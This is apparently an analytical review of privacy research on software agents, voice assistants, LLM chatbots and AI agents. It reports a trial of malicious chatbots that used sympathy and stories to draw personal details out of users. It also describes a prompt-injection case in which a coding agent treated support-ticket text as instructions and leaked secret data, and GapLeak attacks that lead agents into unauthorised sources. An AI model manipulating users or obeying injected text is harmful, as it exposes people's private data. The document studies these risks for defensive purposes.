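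Transparency is meant to show people what a system does with their data. Publishing the source code may not achieve this, because even experts may struggle to tell from it whether a complex system discriminates. Some roboticists have proposed that a robot should display its reasoning as it works, but this can violate privacy. A care robot that explained in a shared room why it was attending to one resident first might reveal that resident's diagnosis to everyone else.

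Designers can also give a system norms, which are formal rules about what it must, may and must not do. A norm could forbid a car to share its location except with the emergency services after a crash. For cases where nobody knows what the norms should be, researchers had begun asking large numbers of people which flows of information they found acceptable. Hardly any norm gets unanimous support, though, and Such leaves open what should happen to the privacy of those who disagree. An agent that acts for one person could follow that person's wishes, but a drone flying over a crowd can't follow everyone's.

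Companies have little reason to adopt any of this voluntarily, so Such wants regulation to require it. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo had objected that compulsory privacy by design could be paternalistic because it denies people the choice of whether to be protected. Such replies that people don't choose freely now. Companies have sometimes designed interfaces to make people disclose more than they otherwise would, and people find it hard to decide well when they know much less than the company. He adds that most privacy-by-design strategies inform people and give them control, which helps them make their own decisions.

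The first part of this reply is convincing. The second fits only three of the eight strategies: inform, control and demonstrate. Designers who minimise data make a decision for users without first asking them. A car that never stores its routes protects a passenger who would have clicked "accept" without reading, but it also stops a passenger who understands the risk from trading those routes for cheaper insurance. A regulator can know that an interface manipulates people without knowing what they would have chosen otherwise. Protective defaults that people can deliberately switch off would answer Pagallo better, provided companies couldn't pester people into doing so.

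### Systems that protect privacy

A *privacy-enhancing* system goes further by helping people protect their privacy. Such insists that it must also be privacy-respecting, because an assistant needs access to much of its user's data in order to protect it.

Most of the paper's examples are personal privacy assistants. One kind would negotiate with apps over what data they may have, then show the user what the apps actually accessed so that the user could revise the permission. That would partly address the problem, noted in the survey, that nobody checks whether a recipient follows its policy. Other assistants would detect violations or act against them. One example Such gives is a script that turns off hidden cameras in a rented home, but he does not discuss when software should be allowed to disable someone else's device.

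Such's more unusual proposal is that autonomous systems should have privacy of their own. A car that withholds its position also protects the people inside it. It could decide whom to tell using trust, reputation and norms, or perhaps a disclosure rule like the 2012 model. It could even withhold data from its own manufacturer, which would address the vendor threat directly. But a system that can withhold data from its vendor might also withhold the user's own data from the user. Such again answers that the system must be privacy-respecting in the first place. The paper doesn't explain why a vendor would build a product that disobeys it, or how the product would stay independent if the vendor could update its software.

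### Deciding about a shared photo

An assistant could also help resolve privacy conflicts over group photos, which the survey had left as an open challenge. Such and Criado (2015) designed a mediator for this in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*. Each person in the photo says who may see it. When they disagree about a viewer, the mediator estimates how willing each of them would be to give way.

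It measures closeness between people on a scale from 0 to 5. A photo's sensitivity S for someone is the closeness of the most distant friend they would let see it, averaged over their groups of friends. The importance I of a disputed viewer is the gap between that viewer's closeness and the cut-off for the viewer's group, or S if the viewer belongs to no group. Willingness to give way is then

W = ½ [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

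In the paper's example, Alice and Bob appear in a photo. Bob would show it to everyone, but Alice would not show it to Eve or Frank. The most distant friend Alice would allow has a closeness of 2, so S is 2. Eve's closeness to Alice is 1, so I is 1 and W is about 0.55. The mediator treats any W above 0.5 as willing.

| Viewer | Alice (wants to refuse) | Bob (wants to share) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
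| Eve | 0.55, willing | 0.34, unwilling | Can see the photo |
| Frank | 0.43, unwilling | 0.71, willing | Cannot see it |

(Bob's figures should be 0.38 and 0.67 if the mediator averages over both of Bob's groups, as the definition requires. The results stay the same.)

If only one side in a dispute over who can see a photo is unwilling to give way, the mediator adopts that side's preference. If people on both sides are unwilling, it hides the photo from the disputed viewer, on the grounds that friends don't want to harm each other. If everyone is willing to give way, the majority decides, and whoever uploaded the photo breaks a tie. Anyone can reject the mediator's proposal, and then they all have to negotiate for themselves.

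To test the rules, Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photos each. The participants chose who could see each photo, learned that others in it disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. The mediator predicted their answers more often than three simpler rules did. Letting anyone veto a viewer came second, followed by majority voting and then letting the uploader decide, as most social networks did. Veto voting failed mainly when the person objected only mildly.

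This is decent evidence that willingness to compromise depends on the situation. But each participant answered alone about an imaginary conflict, so the study doesn't show whether a real group would accept the mediator's proposals.

Users can also gain by exaggerating. Alice could have kept the photo from Eve by claiming to want only one close friend, Charlie, to see it. That would raise S to 4 and lower Alice's willingness over Eve to 0.18. Because Bob is also unwilling, the mediator would then hide the photo from Eve, although a friend called Dan would lose access too. Friends may be too considerate to do this, as the design assumes, but people who learned how the mediator worked would have a reason to try.

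The mediator would also need to know how close everyone is to everyone else. Such and Criado suggest running it within the social network or as an app on top of it. Either option would give this information to the kind of company that the 2017 paper treats as a threat.

### What people want from a privacy agent

Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, asked people in the United States what they would want from AI agents that manage privacy. They first interviewed 12 people who were worried about their data across several apps. Many had trouble keeping track of what they had already shared. One had started posting at 13 and later hid some of the posts. That person had already shared so much that they no longer hesitated to tell ChatGPT things.

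Xu and Li turned the problems into nine ideas for agents and presented them as illustrated stories to 116 other people, each of whom rated and ranked three. The most popular agent would show people what others can find out about them online and suggest ways to become harder to identify. The next most popular were an agent that updates old posts when its user's preferences change and one that regularly deletes the user's history. All three handle at least part of the task for the user, and they act after something has been shared, whereas Such's early work dealt almost entirely with the moment before disclosure.

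The least popular idea was an agent that simulates other people's privacy preferences so that users can respect them. It is the closest of the nine ideas to the photo mediator. Of the 39 people who were shown it, 20 ranked it last of the three ideas they saw. Its median effectiveness rating was still 4 out of 5, so people may have thought it useful but cared more about their own data. All the ratings are based on stories that ended with the agent solving the problem, and nobody used a working version.

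Some participants said that the agent should be independent of social media companies, which reflects the same worry Such has about vendors. Others feared that a single attack on the agent would expose everything. Xu and Li share this concern and describe a case in which a coding agent with broad access to a database treated text in a support ticket as instructions, looked up secret data and posted it in a reply. A privacy agent with access to someone's email and social media accounts would face the same risk from any message it read.

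## From software agents to AI assistants

By 2019 many households owned something close to the agents in Such's early papers. An Amazon Echo or Google Home speaker took spoken commands, used personal data to carry them out, and interacted with other companies' software. In the earlier work on Magentix2 and the 2012 disclosure model, the researchers had written the agents and invented their users. They couldn't rewrite Alexa, so Such and several new colleagues asked people what they thought these products did with their data and what the products should do with it. Later they built their own chatbots and counted what people disclosed to the chatbots.

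Some of the early ideas about software agents also appear in the later work on AI assistants. In a few places a later paper cites an early one, but more often the only link is that the ideas look similar.

### Voice assistants and the missing recipients

The speaker itself only recognises its wake-up word and sends what follows to the provider's cloud, where software works out what the person wants and passes the request to a *skill*, a voice app. Other companies write many of the skills and run them on their own servers, so an order for a taxi may reach both Amazon and Uber. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) reviews the attacks that this arrangement allows and the defences against them.

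Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, interviewed 17 smart speaker owners about where they thought their data went, and many described a simpler process than the real one. Of the 13 who used built-in functions such as weather reports, 10 thought the speaker handled the request by itself. Of the 11 who used other companies' skills, 10 left those companies out when they described how a request was processed. Nobody who used another company's skill or device mentioned that the company could access their data.

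Seventeen interviews can't show how common these beliefs are, but they expose an assumption in the early disclosure models, that agent A knows it is dealing with agent B. In the 2012 model, A even keeps an estimate of what B has learned. These owners couldn't have kept one, because they didn't know B was there. They worried about hackers, governments and advertisers, but not normally about Amazon, Google or the makers of skills, whereas Such's 2017 paper had treated the vendor as a threat. To protect themselves, they switched the speaker off or avoided some of its functions. Only four used it for shopping, mostly to make lists, so buying through an agent, as in the wine example, was still rare among them.

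The paper does not cite the survey of multi-agent systems or the 2012 and 2017 papers, but its proposal that an assistant should learn which data flows a household accepts closely resembles the personal privacy assistants of 2017. As evidence that software can learn such norms, it cites several studies, including two that Such had co-written about social networks.

### Contextual integrity as a questionnaire

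In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021), Abdi, Zhan and colleagues asked people where they thought their data should go. They based the questions on contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which it moves. The sender was always the assistant, and the data always concerned the person speaking to it. They varied the rest, using 15 kinds of data, ten kinds of people who might receive it (such as partners, neighbours and housekeepers) and five kinds of organisation: the assistant's provider, a skill that needed the data, a skill that didn't, advertising agencies and law enforcement.

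The researchers wrote 120 scenarios and gave 24 to each of 1,738 people, about half of whom used a voice assistant. In one scenario, participants imagined ordering a ride by voice and rated how acceptable it would be for the ride company's skill to receive their home address so that the driver knew where to come. They answered on a five-point scale, once with no condition attached and once for each of five protections, such as being notified or being able to review or delete the data.

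The recipient mattered most, whether a person or an organisation. The next most important factor was the kind of data when sharing with a person, and the conditions when sharing with an organisation. Other things being equal, participants found sharing with Amazon or Google about as acceptable as sharing with law enforcement. They were more willing to share with a skill that needed the data. Personal characteristics made much less difference, although participants who worried more about data collection were stricter.

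The 2012 model let an agent tell more to people its principal was close to. The survey results fit this well, since partners came out well ahead of close friends, while neighbours did no better than visitors in general. The results fit less well with how the model set an agent's limits, which was based on its principal's general attitude to privacy. That attitude seems to be a weaker guide than knowing who will receive the data.

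Abdi and colleagues looked for defaults that an assistant could start with by searching the ratings for simple rules that held at least about two-thirds of the time. Sharing with advertising agencies was unacceptable in 86% of the ratings used, sharing with a skill that didn't need the data in 80%, and sharing bank details with any organisation in about 76%. The paper's figures imply that about 65% of all these ratings of organisations were unfavourable, so the rule about advertisers is much more informative than the one about bank details.

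Compared with a flow that had a stated purpose and allowed review or deletion, the odds of an acceptable rating were about 30% as high when the question gave neither a purpose nor a condition, but only about 10% as high when it gave a purpose and no condition. This is odd, because people probably don't object to knowing the purpose. The layout may explain the difference. In the second case, "no condition" appeared in a list beside five protections, which probably made it reflect worse on the company. If so, the survey results overstate how much the protections matter to people.

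The paper cites Such's 2017 paper as its source for the condition about reviewing or deleting data. It also suggests that assistants should start from the general norms and then learn each user's exceptions. For this it cites, among other work, PACMAN, an agent by Gaurav Misra and Such that helps people control access to what they post on social media. Learning these exceptions partly answers a question left open in 2017, about what happens to people who disagree with the majority's norms. The paper also recommends data minimisation, but in the ordinary sense of collecting only what a skill needs. It leaves the old problem of data that concerns several people for later.

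This work on norms then fed back into research on agents. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (2023), by Serramia, Seymour, Criado and Luck, cites the survey and its dataset, and appeared at a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Criado had designed the photo mediator with Such. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), which is about AI agents that make privacy decisions for a particular user, cites both papers.

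### Chatbots that ask for personal data

A voice assistant mostly collects what people happen to say to it. A chatbot built on a large language model can also hold a conversation designed to make them say more. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this in a randomised trial, with Such as the senior author. They built four kinds of chatbot:

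- The benign chatbot simply chatted.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details.
- The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the person's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, and also offered sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

Each kind ran on three open models, so the 502 participants were split into 12 groups of 40 to 45. Participants thought they were giving feedback on a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, and its results agreed well with a human coder's on a sample.

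People disclosed the most to the direct and user-benefit chatbots, with no significant difference between the two, less to the reciprocal chatbot, and the least to the benign one. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the reciprocal chatbot's social strategy the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes not alarming people. Participants saw the reciprocal chatbot as less risky than the direct and user-benefit ones, and trusted it as much as the benign one. One person who had talked to a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

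It is doubtful that reciprocity made people disclose more. They told the reciprocal chatbot more than the benign one, but the benign one rarely asked for anything, which may explain the whole difference. The user-benefit chatbot is a better comparison because it asked about as often as the reciprocal one and had similar instructions, minus the social ones. In that comparison, the social instructions reduced how much people disclosed.

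They may have made the answers more honest, though. Zhan and colleagues checked some participants' claims against the recruitment site's records and confirmed 40 cases of false details. Of these, 33 came from the direct and user-benefit groups, four from the reciprocal groups and three from the benign ones. The software counted false details along with true ones, so the trial doesn't show which chatbot collected the most facts.

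Some of the falsehoods were pseudonyms that people made up on the spot. One participant asked to be called Knight, another Anonymous. As with the wine buyers' pseudonyms, the other details someone reveals can still identify them. The researchers decided not to publish the conversations because details such as the dates and places of someone's career might identify them even without a name.

The trial reverses the role of reciprocity. In the 2012 model, reciprocity is a reason to disclose, because A expects B to disclose something in return. The chatbot had no private life to reveal, so it gave sympathy and other people's stories, and received facts about the user. An agent with the 2012 reciprocity threshold would eventually have stopped disclosing, but people don't track exchanges that way. The malicious partners in the 2012 simulation also didn't try to be likeable.

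It is also unclear whether people felt at ease because of the exchange of information, since the reciprocal chatbot combined several techniques and the trial can't separate their effects. A few participants found the stories inauthentic, but nobody complained about the emotional support. That would fit the diary research on intimacy, which found that responsiveness mattered.

The paper cites neither the survey nor the 2012 and 2017 papers, and it credits the idea of reciprocity to other people's research on online forums and chatbots. Even so, its trial compares the same two motives that the 2012 paper had contrasted, personal benefit and reciprocity. It does cite a 2018 article by Such and Criado on privacy in social media, for the point that users also reveal things about their friends and relatives. Like the citations in the two studies of voice assistants, this suggests that Such's research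 on social networks influenced the later work more than the multi-agent papers did.

The trial covered single conversations, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it used. The larger of its two Llama models drew out significantly more data than either small model, so the results may well understate what a current chatbot could do. Zhan and colleagues call for audits of the apps that people build on commercial models, rather than leaving users to protect themselves.

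Such has also studied third-party apps built on ChatGPT. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, cites a 2026 paper by Carrillo, Martin-Navarro, Ma and Such on how personal data flows through these apps and how that relates to their privacy policies. The topic is related to the complaint about policy matching in Such's own survey.

### Assistants that act through the user's accounts

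The newest assistants are agents in nearly the original sense. They read a user's email and documents, then send messages and fill in forms on the user's behalf. Other researchers have begun to test whether these agents disclose only the information a task requires.

Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, call this data minimisation. They gave agents 246 tasks on copies of real websites, along with emails or chats that mixed useful information with irrelevant private facts. One agent, asked to approve a code change, also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence in its comment. Agents leaked irrelevant facts in 12% to 46% of cases. Models appeared more careful when asked whether a disclosure would be appropriate than they were when carrying out tasks.

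Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that required moving information between applications such as email, calendars and documents. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework, in 94.4%. One agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was asked to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a sensitive background check.

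These figures probably overstate everyday leakage, because the researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing. They sometimes asked for a briefing that could stand on its own, which encourages an agent to add related details. But they never asked for the protected facts, and agents could complete every task without them.

To decide which disclosures in the test were wrong, Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each one three times in the role of each of Westin's three types. They kept only the cases in which all three types objected, then checked them against privacy policies. Westin's categories predict people's behaviour poorly, but that matters less when they are used only to filter out doubtful cases. A bigger weakness is that the judgements came from a model, whereas the 2021 survey asked people.

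The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average they leaked credit card information at a rate of 17.1% and social security numbers at 29.4%, but booking details at 76.5% and personal preferences at 84.7%. They seem to recognise data that looks secret but give less weight to who will receive it, the factor that mattered most to people in the 2021 survey. The seller in the Magentix2 experiment also needed a buyer's preferences to predict what the buyer would accept.

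These tests check whether a task required the facts an agent disclosed, whereas Such's early survey used "data minimisation" to mean limiting a recipient's ability to link facts about the same person. An agent that ordered wine a hundred times from one account, giving the merchant only what each order required, would pass AgentDAM, yet the merchant would have a full profile of the agent's principal. An agent that used a new pseudonym for each order but mentioned its principal's health would fail, although the merchant might never connect that remark with the other orders.

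Necessity is probably the more practical standard for an assistant that writes from its principal's email address, since it can seldom use a pseudonym there. But a test that scores each task separately will miss what a recipient can piece together over months, and what happens to the data if the recipient passes it on.

*GapLeak* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent that lacks information it needs for a task searches sources it has no permission to use, and a manipulated website then gets it to disclose what it found. Telling the agent to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The paper's explanation is that data minimisation limits what an agent is authorised to use but not what it can reach. An agent with access to someone's mailbox can reach everything in it, whereas each agent in the 2012 simulation had ten attributes to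 disclose.
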